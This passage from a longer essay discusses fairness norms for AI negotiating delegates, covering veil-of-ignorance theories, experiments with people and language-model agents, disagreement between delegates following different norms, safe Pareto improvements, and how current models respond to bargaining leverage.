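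If the strong side can earn 70 alone and the weak side nothing, the strong side will reject an equal split of 100. A principal behind the veil then faces an even chance of 70 or nothing, which is worth only 17.5 to the cautious principal. Nash's rule, with the outside options as threat points, gives the strong side 85 and the weak side 15, which is worth 42.9. Giving the strong side the 70 it could earn elsewhere and the weak side 30 is worth 47.9. The cautious principal therefore chooses the outside-option principle, which splits the total equally unless one side could do better by leaving, and then gives that side what it could earn elsewhere.

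The case for equal shares depends on how likely the principal is to be the strong side. In the example without threats, the cautious principal prefers a guaranteed 50 only if that chance is below about 55%. The case also weakens as the number of deals grows. A firm whose delegate settles thousands of small contracts a year, half of them from the strong side, ends up close to the average, so an equal split gives it little protection. Ruling out threats would still save it 5 on every contract.

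### Harsanyi, Rawls and Binmore

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi imagined a chooser with an equal chance of becoming anyone in society. The chooser's expected utility is the average of everyone's utility, so it picks the arrangement with the highest average. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that this result is utilitarian, and that not knowing who you will be does not by itself give priority to the worst off. Harsanyi's veil hides only the chooser's identity, but the chooser knows the odds and everyone's utilities, and can compare one person's utility with another's.

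Behind Rawls's veil, the parties do not know their own characteristics or what they value in life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do know general facts about psychology and economics, and that they share certain fundamental interests. They have no probabilities for the positions they might occupy. Rawls argued that, because some positions might be intolerable, they would judge each arrangement by its worst position, a rule called maximin. *Rational choice and the original position* (Gaus and Thrasher, 2015) places this argument in the middle of his career and describes a later shift towards what it would be reasonable to choose.

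Harsanyi's approach and maximin can select very different terms. Suppose one rule encourages investment and leaves the strong side with 100 and the weak side with 40, while another leaves both with 45. Harsanyi's chooser, with square-root utility, values the first rule as much as a guaranteed 66.6 and so prefers it. Maximin selects the second, which lowers the strong side's payoff by 55 to raise the weak side's by 5. Harsanyi thought this much caution irrational. Rawls defended it on the grounds that the parties have no basis for assigning equal odds and that their whole lives are at stake. The second reason matters little for a delegate negotiating one contract among many, though it would matter in a negotiation over a family's only home.

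*Natural justice* (Binmore, 2005) reconciles the two theories by assigning each to a different environment. If an outside power enforces whatever the parties agree behind the veil, they do best to follow Harsanyi's theory. Without such a power, someone who draws the worse role has no reason to accept it and can call for another draw. Terms last only if neither party wants to draw again, and such terms give both sides equal gains over what they would have had without the deal, which is the egalitarian solution. This solution needs a common scale for comparing gains. According to Binmore, the scale comes from social evolution, which has given members of a society shared habits of comparison.

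The three answers differ even in a small problem. In the earlier example, A and B divide one unit of a good. A's value is its share x, and B's is √(1 − x). The table gives A's share under each answer.

| Answer | Neither side has anything without a deal | A can secure 0.4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi: highest average utility | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rawls: largest possible worst holding | 0.5 | 0.5 |
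| Binmore: equal gains in utility | 0.618 | 0.822 |

Harsanyi's answer favours A because B's last portions are worth little to B. Rawls compared positions by resources such as income and wealth instead of by satisfaction, so his answer here is half each. Only Binmore's answer depends on A's outside option. It would also depend on threats if the designer included them in the starting point, so a designer who chooses Binmore's version still needs a separate reason to exclude them.

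Harsanyi's version also rewards a delegate for overstating its gains, while Binmore's egalitarian rule rewards understating them. If B's delegate doubles all its reported utilities under Harsanyi's rule, B gets the whole unit. Rawls's version avoids both problems when the parties are dividing money, because the delegates can count it.

### What people choose

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested whether a veil changes the principles people choose for an AI system. Across five online studies they recruited 2,508 people, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension tests. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different density. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the denser fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players.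 Some chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

The table shows the effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share of people who choose to help from 50% to 72%.

| Study | Participants recruited | Design | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
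|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the task | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Game played in real time | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, which are much smaller than the first study's. The null result in study 5 is hard to explain if the veil works purely through calculation. Participants saw charts of who would get what, so they had the information needed to protect themselves against a bad draw. Without words such as "most disadvantaged", the veil made no detectable difference to their choices.

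After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose now. This comes closest to testing whether a strong principal would keep to a fair rule. In study 2, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged moved from a poor field to a rich one, where that principle would no longer help them. Of those who had first chosen behind the veil, 66% repeated their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among participants who had chosen the largest total harvest and then moved to a poor field, the corresponding figures were only 29% and 33%. But the second round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by repeating their choice. The difference between veiled and unveiled participants also disappeared in studies 4 and 5.

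The participants' explanations suggest that fairness mattered more than fear of drawing a bad position. In study 1, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because participants gave their explanations after choosing, and "fair" is a natural description of a choice to help the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch, in which people behind a veil gave the worst off more priority when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves.

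None of these people bargained. Each chose alone and anonymously for a whole group, the other players could not refuse, and nobody lost a deal by being generous. The studies are evidence of which principles people favour, but they provide little evidence of whether those people would let a delegate give up money in a negotiation. The researchers told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, that they had tested only one kind of task and would like to see whether the results hold across regions and cultures.

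The options offered also matter, since participants given only two principles could not choose a compromise. In an older experiment, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered four principles to 34 groups of five students in Poland, Canada and the United States. Each group had to agree unanimously on a principle that would determine its members' pay, before anyone knew which income they would draw. Only one group chose the principle Rawls predicted, making the lowest income as high as possible, and only one chose the highest average income. Twenty-three chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, which is similar to the floor a designer could add to Nash's rule.

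Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, ran the same experiment with groups of language-model agents. Of 33 groups, 29 chose to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum, and three failed to agree, compared with seven of the human groups. The results varied with the model and the language. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, against four of 33 with American models. When the agents' descriptions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups reached no agreement, against four of 34 in English. The agents had only symbolic payoffs, so their choices show which principles the models tend to endorse. If a developer let a delegate work out for itself what its principal would accept behind a veil of ignorance, changing the model or the language of the prompt could change the terms. The developer would do better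 to fix the rule in advance.

### Honouring a choice nobody made

A principal that already knows it is strong can object that it never agreed to terms behind a veil of ignorance, just as Gauthier's readers can object that they never made the bargain he describes. Similarly, two homeowners who don't know whose house will burn can both gain by agreeing to share the loss, but if they never made that agreement, the owner whose house survives owes the other nothing.

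One reply comes from updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. In the standard example, someone who is very good at predicting you tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he pays you 10,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay him 100 on heads. The coin lands heads and he asks for the 100. Paying gains you nothing now, but an updateless agent pays because the policy of paying was worth 4,950 on average before the toss. In the bargaining case, the strong side is like someone who has seen heads. By settling for 50 instead of 70, it follows a policy that would have brought it an extra 20 if it had turned out weak.

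The comparison holds only if the other side would also have conceded with the roles reversed. The predictor in the coin toss provides that link, but a negotiation may have nothing like it. Suppose a principal has an even chance of being the strong side and always offers an equal split when strong, while its counterparty always takes 70 when strong. The principal then gets 50 or 30, which is worth a certain 39.4 if it has square-root utility, compared with 47.9 if both sides used their strength. It gains from the generous policy only if the other side is more than about 81% likely to share it. A risk-neutral principal gains nothing even when the other side is certain to share the policy, unless the policy also avoids losses from threats. Delegates that could inspect each other's code would have an advantage over people, because each could offer fair terms only to counterparties built to return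 them.

The coin puzzle has stated odds and an obvious moment before the toss, but a real principal's situation has neither. Suppose a large firm is the strong side in 80% of its negotiations. If it imagines choosing a policy before it knew anything about itself, it has an even chance of being strong and may accept the equal split. If it imagines choosing on the day it bought the delegate, it expects to get 70 four times in five and 30 otherwise. Even with square-root utility, that gamble is worth a certain 60.7, so the firm rejects the equal split. If it imagines choosing on the morning of the talks, it already knows it is strong, and no veil is left. The instruction to follow the policy you would have chosen in advance doesn't specify which of these standpoints to use. A defender of updateless reasoning has to explain why the firm should use the earliest one, which happens to produce fairness,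 and nobody has given an explanation that would persuade a firm that does not already care about fairness.

Harsanyi and Rawls used the veil to describe what impartial people would judge right, and relied on people's willingness to act on that judgment. They were not trying to persuade such a firm, but Binmore did want an answer that works for selfish parties. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) argues that fairness norms evolved as a way to select one efficient equilibrium from the infinitely many in the repeated game our prehuman ancestors played. Since every candidate is already an equilibrium, a strong party that expects others to follow the norm does best to follow it too. Such a norm protects the weak only in lasting relationships, where the other side can respond to a breach, so it does not protect the weaker of two delegates that meet only once. Binmore's account also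 gives no independent reason to think that the norm is right.

A developer's position is different, because it may have to choose one objective for thousands of copies before knowing which principals will use them or on which side. Its ignorance is real, so it doesn't have to imagine an earlier self. But the odds that a copy will serve the stronger side still depend on the developer's customers. A delegate sold mainly to large employers for negotiating with job applicants will nearly always be on the stronger side, and a choice based on those odds would favor using that strength. To get a fair delegate, the developer has to count the applicants as well as its customers.

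### Who counts

So far only the two bargaining parties have been behind the veil, which can make a harmful deal look fair. Suppose two firms agree to raise their prices. Each gains 50, and a hundred customers lose 1.5 each. If the chooser can only turn out to be one of the firms, the deal is ideal, since both firms get the same and neither could do better. Once the chooser could also be any of the customers, the average outcome is a loss of about 0.5, so Harsanyi's chooser rejects the deal. A maximin chooser also rejects it if the customers are already the worst off.

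The veil can also include people with no bargaining power. Gauthier's proviso protects only those with whom someone wants to cooperate, but Rawls's and Harsanyi's choosers might turn out to be anyone, including a person with nothing to offer. Suppose A and B can divide 100 without C, who has nothing. For a chooser with square-root utility and an equal chance of being each person, an even three-way split is worth a certain 33.3 and an even split between A and B is worth 22.2, so the chooser would include C. In actual bargaining, A and B would rather leave C out, since each then gets 50 instead of 33.3. Binmore's version does not prevent this, because C has no way to call for a new draw. Any share for C would have to come from a law, the developer, or principals who care what happens to C.

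A designer who looks beyond the negotiating parties must also decide whose interests to count. Future people and animals can neither negotiate nor report their preferences, so someone would have to estimate their utilities. Neuman suggests that once AI agents have lasting goals of their own, an adequate veil might have to hide whether the chooser will be human or artificial, though he keeps human welfare primary until there are stronger grounds for giving AI systems moral standing. If AI systems counted, one that could make a thousand copies of itself would take up a thousand places in the lottery under Harsanyi's rule and pull the average towards its own preferences. Maximin does not depend on how many individuals are in each position, so copying would not help the system unless the copies were worse off than everyone else.

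The veil can also leave out too much. Neuman describes a criticism, made by Iris Marion Young, Charles Mills and others, that an impartial standpoint can hide how people came to be disadvantaged and present the outlook of dominant groups as universal. The same can happen in a commercial dispute. Suppose B is weak because A cheated it out of 40 last year. Behind a veil that shows only today's strong and weak positions, B's weakness looks like bad luck, and the parties would choose 50 each from today's 100. A rule that also made A repay the 40 would leave A with 10 and B with 90. The veil can hide earned claims too, such as those of the Vienna quiz winners, whom most participants on both sides thought entitled to more than half. Rawls's parties choose general rules, so they could adopt one that respects earned claims and corrects past wrongs. The delegate would then need to know the history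 of each dispute, and its principal would have a reason to supply a favourable version.

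## When two delegates follow different fairness norms

Suppose A and B can divide 100, A can earn 40 by honest work elsewhere, and both principals use fair delegates. A's delegate follows Gauthier's proviso, under which A is entitled to what it could produce alone, and asks for 70, which is that 40 plus half of the remaining 60. B's delegate follows the outside-option principle, under which A's 40 doesn't affect the split because it is less than half, and asks for 50. The claims add up to 120. If neither delegate moves, A earns 40 elsewhere, B gets nothing, and together they lose 60.

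The delegates are in normative disagreement, meaning that each follows a defensible but different rule for dividing gains. Neither has lied or made a threat. Refusing unfair demands some of the time does little to help. A still gets 40 without a deal, so B can accept a demand for 70 at most a third of the time if it wants to leave A no better off than with 50.

### One game, several fair answers

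*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies the problem with a small game. Two people, A and B, each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The table shows what each fairness norm recommends, with gains counted from zero.

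| Rule | Recommendation | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (largest total) | Bach | 4 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | Toss a fair coin between the two | 3 | 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Toss a fair coin between the two | 3 | 1.5 |

The coin toss wins under Nash's rule because the product of the two average payoffs is 4.5, while either concert alone gives 4. Both delegates must see the same toss, because if each tosses its own coin, they choose the same concert only half the time and the average payoffs fall to 1.5 and 0.75.

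Impartial rules, which ignore who is A and who is B, sometimes agree. If the two concerts had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial rule would lead to a fair coin flip. Every impartial rule also rules out (1, 11) when (15, 10) is available, because (1, 11) has a smaller total, a wider gap and a lower payoff for the worse-off party. The rules can conflict in lopsided games like the concert game, where impartiality allows more than one answer.

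Delegates can fail to coordinate even when each follows the rule that favours the other side. If A's delegate follows the egalitarian rule and B's follows the utilitarian one, A's delegate goes to Stravinsky, B's goes to Bach, and both principals get nothing.

### Testing agents from separate training runs

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four environments. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid picking up coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of their colour, so they do best together if each takes only their own.

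The other two environments, the concert game repeated many times and a new version of the Coin Game, allow normative disagreement. The new Coin Game has two kinds of coin. Both players must step on a "Cooperation" coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect a "Disagreement" coin. Always taking Cooperation coins gives the largest total, but one player then earns more than the other. A rule that takes inequality into account lets the poorer player occasionally take a Disagreement coin.

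Stastny and colleagues used two learning algorithms. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, adjusts an agent's behaviour partly according to how the change will affect what the other agent learns next. It has no explicit fairness rule. The other algorithm, a form of tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and another to punish the other agent when it departs from the cooperative policy. The researchers used either a utilitarian measure or an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent earnings. They did not train agents on Nash's rule.

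They then compared agents that had trained together with agents from separate training runs, as two companies' delegates would be. Their score measures how much the agents cooperated, from 0 for a complete breakdown to 1 for the best outcome under at least one of the rules in the experiment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the other two environments, separately trained agents with the same rule did slightly worse than training partners, and those with different rules did much worse.

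The evidence from LOLA is weaker than that from tit-for-tat. In the concert game, separate LOLA runs settled on different concerts, and the resulting agents failed when paired. But in the new Coin Game, most LOLA agents ended up close to the egalitarian outcome. Stastny and colleagues labelled the ones slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" and found little extra failure when the two groups were paired. Training on a rule also did not reliably produce an agent that followed it, even in the concert game, which has only two options. Some tit-for-tat agents trained there on the utilitarian measure learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded those runs.

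### Agents that can change norms

The tit-for-tat agents handled disagreement badly. In the concert game, the algorithm did not count a clash of rules as a breach, so the agent had no response and kept choosing its own concert. In the new Coin Game, it counted some of the other agent's attempts to play fairly as cheating and punished them.

Stastny and colleagues therefore built norm-adaptive agents, each of which has a set of acceptable rules and starts with one of them. If the other agent seems to be following a different rule, the agent draws again from its set. It punishes only behaviour that it cannot explain this way. In the concert game, agents reached a good outcome unless they had no rule in common. The table gives the scores in the new Coin Game.

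| First agent's rules | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scores 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raises that to 0.69, and making the first flexible raises it to 0.91. The opposite pairing of single rules scores 0.92, probably because each agent follows the rule that favours the other. In the concert game, excess generosity also leads to a clash, but in the Coin Game one player can decline an extra coin.

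These agents were small neural networks in toy worlds, and each knew the other's rewards exactly. Later work with language models has not isolated the effect of fairness norms in the same way. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) introduced a variant of the board game Diplomacy as a test for language models, and proved that on one of its boards two neighbouring players prefer different efficient equilibria. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), Claude 2 ranked among the best at reaching agreement with copies of itself, but ranked lower with other models. Different fairness norms could explain that, but so could many other differences between these models, which are now outdated.

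In a more recent experiment by Deck and colleagues, Chinese and American models differed in the principles they chose. Two principals who each tell a current model to "be fair" might therefore give their delegates different rules without knowing it. The models did not bargain against each other, so the experiment does not show how often such differences would cause talks to fail.

### The cost of being flexible

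A flexible agent, one that accepts both the utilitarian and the inequity-averse rule, can be exploited because it will follow the inequity-averse rule whenever it meets an agent that accepts only that one. Suppose each principal in the concert game can choose either a delegate that insists on the rule favouring its side or a flexible one. Two flexible delegates that draw at random until they match will end up at each concert equally often. The payoffs below list A's first and ignore the few rounds this takes.

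| | B's delegate insists on the egalitarian rule | B's delegate is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A's delegate insists on the utilitarian rule | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A's delegate is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a version of Chicken. Insisting is the better choice for either principal if it thinks the other's delegate is less than one third likely to insist. If both principals think so, both insist and get nothing. A delegate that usually, but not always, draws its favourite rule has a milder form of the same problem, because it will do better against flexible counterparts but take longer to agree with those that lean the other way.

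Stastny and colleagues show that better engineering cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose each rule has a pair of policies in which neither side can gain by switching. If A plays its utilitarian policy against B's egalitarian policy, A cannot get more than the 2 it receives in the egalitarian pair, because otherwise it would have had a reason to abandon that pair. By the same argument, B cannot get more than the 1 it receives in the utilitarian pair. Two delegates that nobody can exploit can therefore get at most 2 and 1 when their rules differ, even if they communicate perfectly. A delegate that does better than this against a range of rules must be open to exploitation. Delegates can also do much worse than 2 and 1, since they may punish each other indefinitely if each treats the other's norm as a breach.

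The delegates could adopt a further norm for settling disputes about norms, but the principals may disagree about that too. In the concert game, for example, tossing a coin between the utilitarian and egalitarian answers gives exactly the same result as Nash's rule. B gets 1.5 from the coin toss but 2 under the egalitarian rule, so B can object that this seemingly neutral compromise is just another rule that favours A.

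### Choosing the norm that pays

People tend to think the norm that favours them is fairer. A 1997 review of self-serving bias in bargaining, by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, describes a study by David Messick and Keith Sentis. Participants imagined that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours at the same job. Those who imagined being the ten-hour worker thought that person should get about $35, which is close to equal hourly pay. Those who imagined being the seven-hour worker thought the ten-hour worker should get about $30, since more of them favoured paying both the same.

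Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues also had pairs of participants negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit based on a real road accident case in Texas. Both sides read the same testimony and earned a bonus for accurately guessing what a judge had awarded, but plaintiffs still guessed higher than defendants. When participants learned their roles before reading the testimony, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Only the timing differed, so the bias seems to arise while people interpret the facts. Winners' and losers' views of fairness differed much less in the Vienna quiz experiment, which fits this explanation because a quiz score leaves little to interpret.

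Even an unbiased principal can install a self-serving norm by working out which respectable rule benefits it most. A firm with good alternatives would choose a baseline that counts outside options, and a job applicant with none would choose an equal split. Each rule is impartial in form, and each principal could defend its choice in public. Principals that would be embarrassed to build a delegate that makes threats might do this without hesitation.

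Principals would have less reason to choose a delegate that insists on its norm if the other side's delegate were likely to insist too, as the Chicken table shows. A developer that sells the same delegate to both sides can also remove the choice by fixing one rule for everyone. If principals do choose, the accident experiment gives them another reason to choose behind a veil of ignorance.

### Changing what happens when talks fail

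Another approach reduces the harm from a disagreement about fairness without resolving it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed changing delegates' instructions so that every principal does at least as well as under the original instructions, no matter how the delegates would have played. They called this a safe Pareto improvement. In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

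In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both commissions send troops, the countries fight a devastating war. Suppose the countries tell the commissions to send only their leaders, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions face the same choices with the same incentives, so they should make the same demands as before. If both demand the desert, the result is now a harmless stand-off. Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one, since otherwise a country that sent troops could take advantage of one that had not.

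Simulated conflict applies the same idea to a fight with uncertain results. Suppose A and B claim land worth 100, A would win a war 70% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 15. On average, war leaves A with 55 and B with 15. If the delegates cannot agree, they could instead hold a lottery that gives A a 70% chance of getting the land and B a 30% chance. A then gets 70 on average and B gets 30, so each side keeps the 15 it would have lost by fighting.

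This leaves the stronger side's advantage in place. A finishes 40 ahead of B after the lottery, just as it would after the war. The same is true of extortion. Suppose A can spend 5 to make B lose 40, and the principals agree that A will not carry out the threat if talks fail, but that both delegates will bargain as if it would. A breakdown now leaves both sides at zero instead of −5 and −40. But if the delegates settle by Nash's rule, A still gets 67.5, so a principal that objects to rewarding threats has gained only protection from the harm.

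The strong side, A, has a reason to accept an arrangement that reduces the damage from conflict without changing who concedes. A would refuse an equal split of the land, which would give it 50, less than the 55 it expects from war. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards a stand-in target, rely on the same principle.

### Why the improvement has to be safe

When talks might fail, the principals often can't just agree on a settlement that both prefer to the outcome they expect, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In Chicken, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will think an even chance of going first is an improvement. Each also has a reason to claim to expect this even if they don't. A safe improvement avoids this dispute because it is better for both sides whatever they expect.

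Sauerberg and Oesterheld have the delegates play a "token game", whose moves have no effect of their own. The principals commit in advance to a real outcome for each result of the game. Suppose the principals in the concert game can also pay each other and that payoffs are in money. They could agree on the following outcomes.

| Delegates' choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
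|---|---|---|
| Both Bach | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Different concerts | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

Each of A's payoffs moves halfway towards 4, which halves the differences between them without changing their relative sizes, so A's delegate has no reason to play differently. B gains nothing, and no agreement of this kind could help it. Bach gives the largest total, 5, so B's payoff of 1 there cannot rise without reducing A's. B's other payoffs are 0 and 2, and any rescaling that keeps 1 fixed and raises one of them would lower the other. The gains from a safe improvement can therefore be very unequal, even though it harms nobody.

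Both principals can gain by selling an outsider the right to any money left over from the following arrangement. Whatever the delegates choose, the principals go to Bach together, then transfer money so that each ends up with what the delegates' choices would have earned them in the original game. This leaves 1 over when both delegates chose Stravinsky and 5 when they clashed. The principals sell the right to this money before the delegates play. If buyers expect Stravinsky 40% of the time and a clash 20% of the time, the right is worth 1.4, and splitting that price gives each principal an extra 0.7 whatever the delegates do. The buyer must have no way to influence the delegates, because it profits most when they clash.

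Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. They found that allowing payments made safe improvements from token games much more common and larger. Payments also made it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, because the parties could use them to shift gains between themselves.

### Disagreement about the fallback

The dispute about fairness can return when the two delegates follow different norms. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two parties who will fight a war unless they agree on a lottery to replace it. One will accept only a lottery at the true odds of winning the war, and the other insists on 50/50.

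*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for delegates that can read each other's code. Each delegate first works out the result of the two original strategies. If that result is wasteful, each names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and they choose from the overlap. If there is no overlap, the original result stands.

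Each delegate's set of fallbacks has to be generous enough to overlap with the other's, but not so generous that it encourages the other side to demand more. In the concert game, B gets 1 even if it gives in and goes to Bach, so A can safely offer fallbacks that give B exactly 1. B gains nothing by holding out for them. Likewise, B can offer fallbacks that give A exactly 2. The two sets meet at 2 for A and 1 for B, which the delegates can reach with a lottery that gives equal chances to Bach, Stravinsky and no concert. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side does at least as well by its own estimate if it adds these fallbacks. If both add them, each gets at least what it would get by conceding everything.

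This guarantee helps only when failure would leave a party worse off than conceding everything. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 and neither can pay from its own pocket. Conceding everything then leaves a party with nothing, so the guarantee protects B from losing 40 to a threat. But it doesn't help with an ordinary failure to agree, such as when the delegates ask for 70 and 50. A then has 40 and B has nothing, so neither is worse off than if it had conceded everything.

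The proof assumes that the delegates commit at the same time, know each other's payoffs, and do not expect others to bargain harder against a delegate that offers a fallback. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes plans to test and relax these assumptions at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that the 2024 procedure is flawed because it offers the fallback even to a counterpart that the offer has made more aggressive.

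Making breakdown less harmful can have the same effect on principals. Suppose B would demand 50 if a breakdown meant war, but demands 60 once it knows that a lottery will replace the war. A may then do worse than if it had never agreed to the lottery. One remedy is for A to take part only if its participation leaves B's demands unchanged, but A can check this only if it can see how B's delegate would have acted otherwise. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found current language models mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, though it describes this evidence as anecdotal. For now, principals who want simulated conflict would have to write it into their delegates' instructions.

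## Building a fairness norm into a language-model delegate

A principal can easily instruct a delegate to "split the gains equally", but how much this changes the terms depends on how the delegate bargains without the instruction. Removing the threat point from a language model's objective achieves little if the model already ignores leverage. If the model follows leverage closely, the instruction has to override a strong tendency. Recent experiments have found evidence of both behaviors, and which one appears seems to depend on how the model learns about the leverage.

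### How current models respond to leverage

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four of OpenAI's smaller models bargain over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so a price of $230,000 would split the gain equally. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. Human pairs given the same task in an earlier experiment had settled at a median of $230,000.

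The researchers then rewrote the prompts to give one side a strong or weak bargaining position. A strong seller owned a sought-after house and was in no hurry, and a weak seller wanted to sell "come what may" in a recession. A strong buyer had similar houses to choose from, and a weak buyer had young children, a cramped apartment and no other leads. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars when the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby.

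| Situation | Expected effect on price | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated advantage | None | 225.0 | 228.5 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Strong seller | Up | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | Down | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | Down | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | Up | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

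GPT-4o-mini gave the buyer the whole gain every time, and GPT-4.1-nano gave it to the seller in all four unequal situations. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got $8,700 more than the confident one. Only GPT-4.1-mini moved in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's position changed.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the models settle on fixed points regardless of leverage. But the prompts changed only the story and left both walk-away prices the same. If those prices already sum up each side's alternatives, Nash's rule gives $230,000 in every row, and a model would be right to ignore the story. That doesn't explain the models' behavior either, since they rarely settled at $230,000. The human pairs saw only the version with no stated advantage, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have used the leverage better.

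Leverage has a much larger effect when the prompt gives it as a number. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who did not. The prompts gave both sides the payoff formulas and each side's discount factor, which measures its patience. These figures accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced.

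Bargaining theory predicts an effect of this kind. In the simplest version of Rubinstein's game, where both sides know everything, the side that makes the first offer gets a share of

(1 − δB)/(1 − δAδB),

where δA is its own discount factor and δB is the other side's. If A keeps 80% of a payoff's value per round and B keeps 90%, A gets 36%. If A also keeps 90%, it gets 53%.

Liang and Xu point out that a principal can choose the per-round loss stated in its delegate's prompt. A firm that loses 20% per round can deploy a delegate that bargains as if the loss were 10%, and this may never hurt the firm if the talks end quickly. It is an easy way to gain leverage, and baselines that exclude threats to harm would not prevent it, because being patient hurts nobody. An equal split would remove the advantage, since it does not depend on how long either side can wait.

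The two experiments used different models and games, so the contrast between words and numbers is the most likely explanation but not a certain one. The split also varied by provider. When copies of one model played both sides, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A principal's choice of provider can therefore greatly raise or lower its share, even if nobody chose a norm.

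A model may also know what the other side wants and fail to use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about their partners' preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better terms. The final agreements mostly followed the opening offers. A fairness rule such as equal gains needs an estimate of both sides' valuations, which the models can apparently produce, but a delegate could estimate the equal-gain agreement correctly and still settle on terms closer to the first offer.

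### Habits that resemble fairness

Untrained models often look generous. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review that compares models with people across families of games, finds the models fairer, more cooperative or closer to game-theoretic equilibrium in bargaining, cooperation and coordination. These traits can conflict. In an ultimatum game, the equilibrium for selfish players is to offer almost nothing, so a model closer to equilibrium is less fair. Some of the evidence is also old, such as a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people.

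Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared how people and models reach similar results. They recruited 216 Americans to trade colored chips in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and to groups of agents programmed to maximise expected gain. For most of the colors, each player knew only its own values, and a player who never traded gained nothing. In the three-color version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain, and language models could match them, at 62%. The programmed agents reached between 74% and 80% across the versions.

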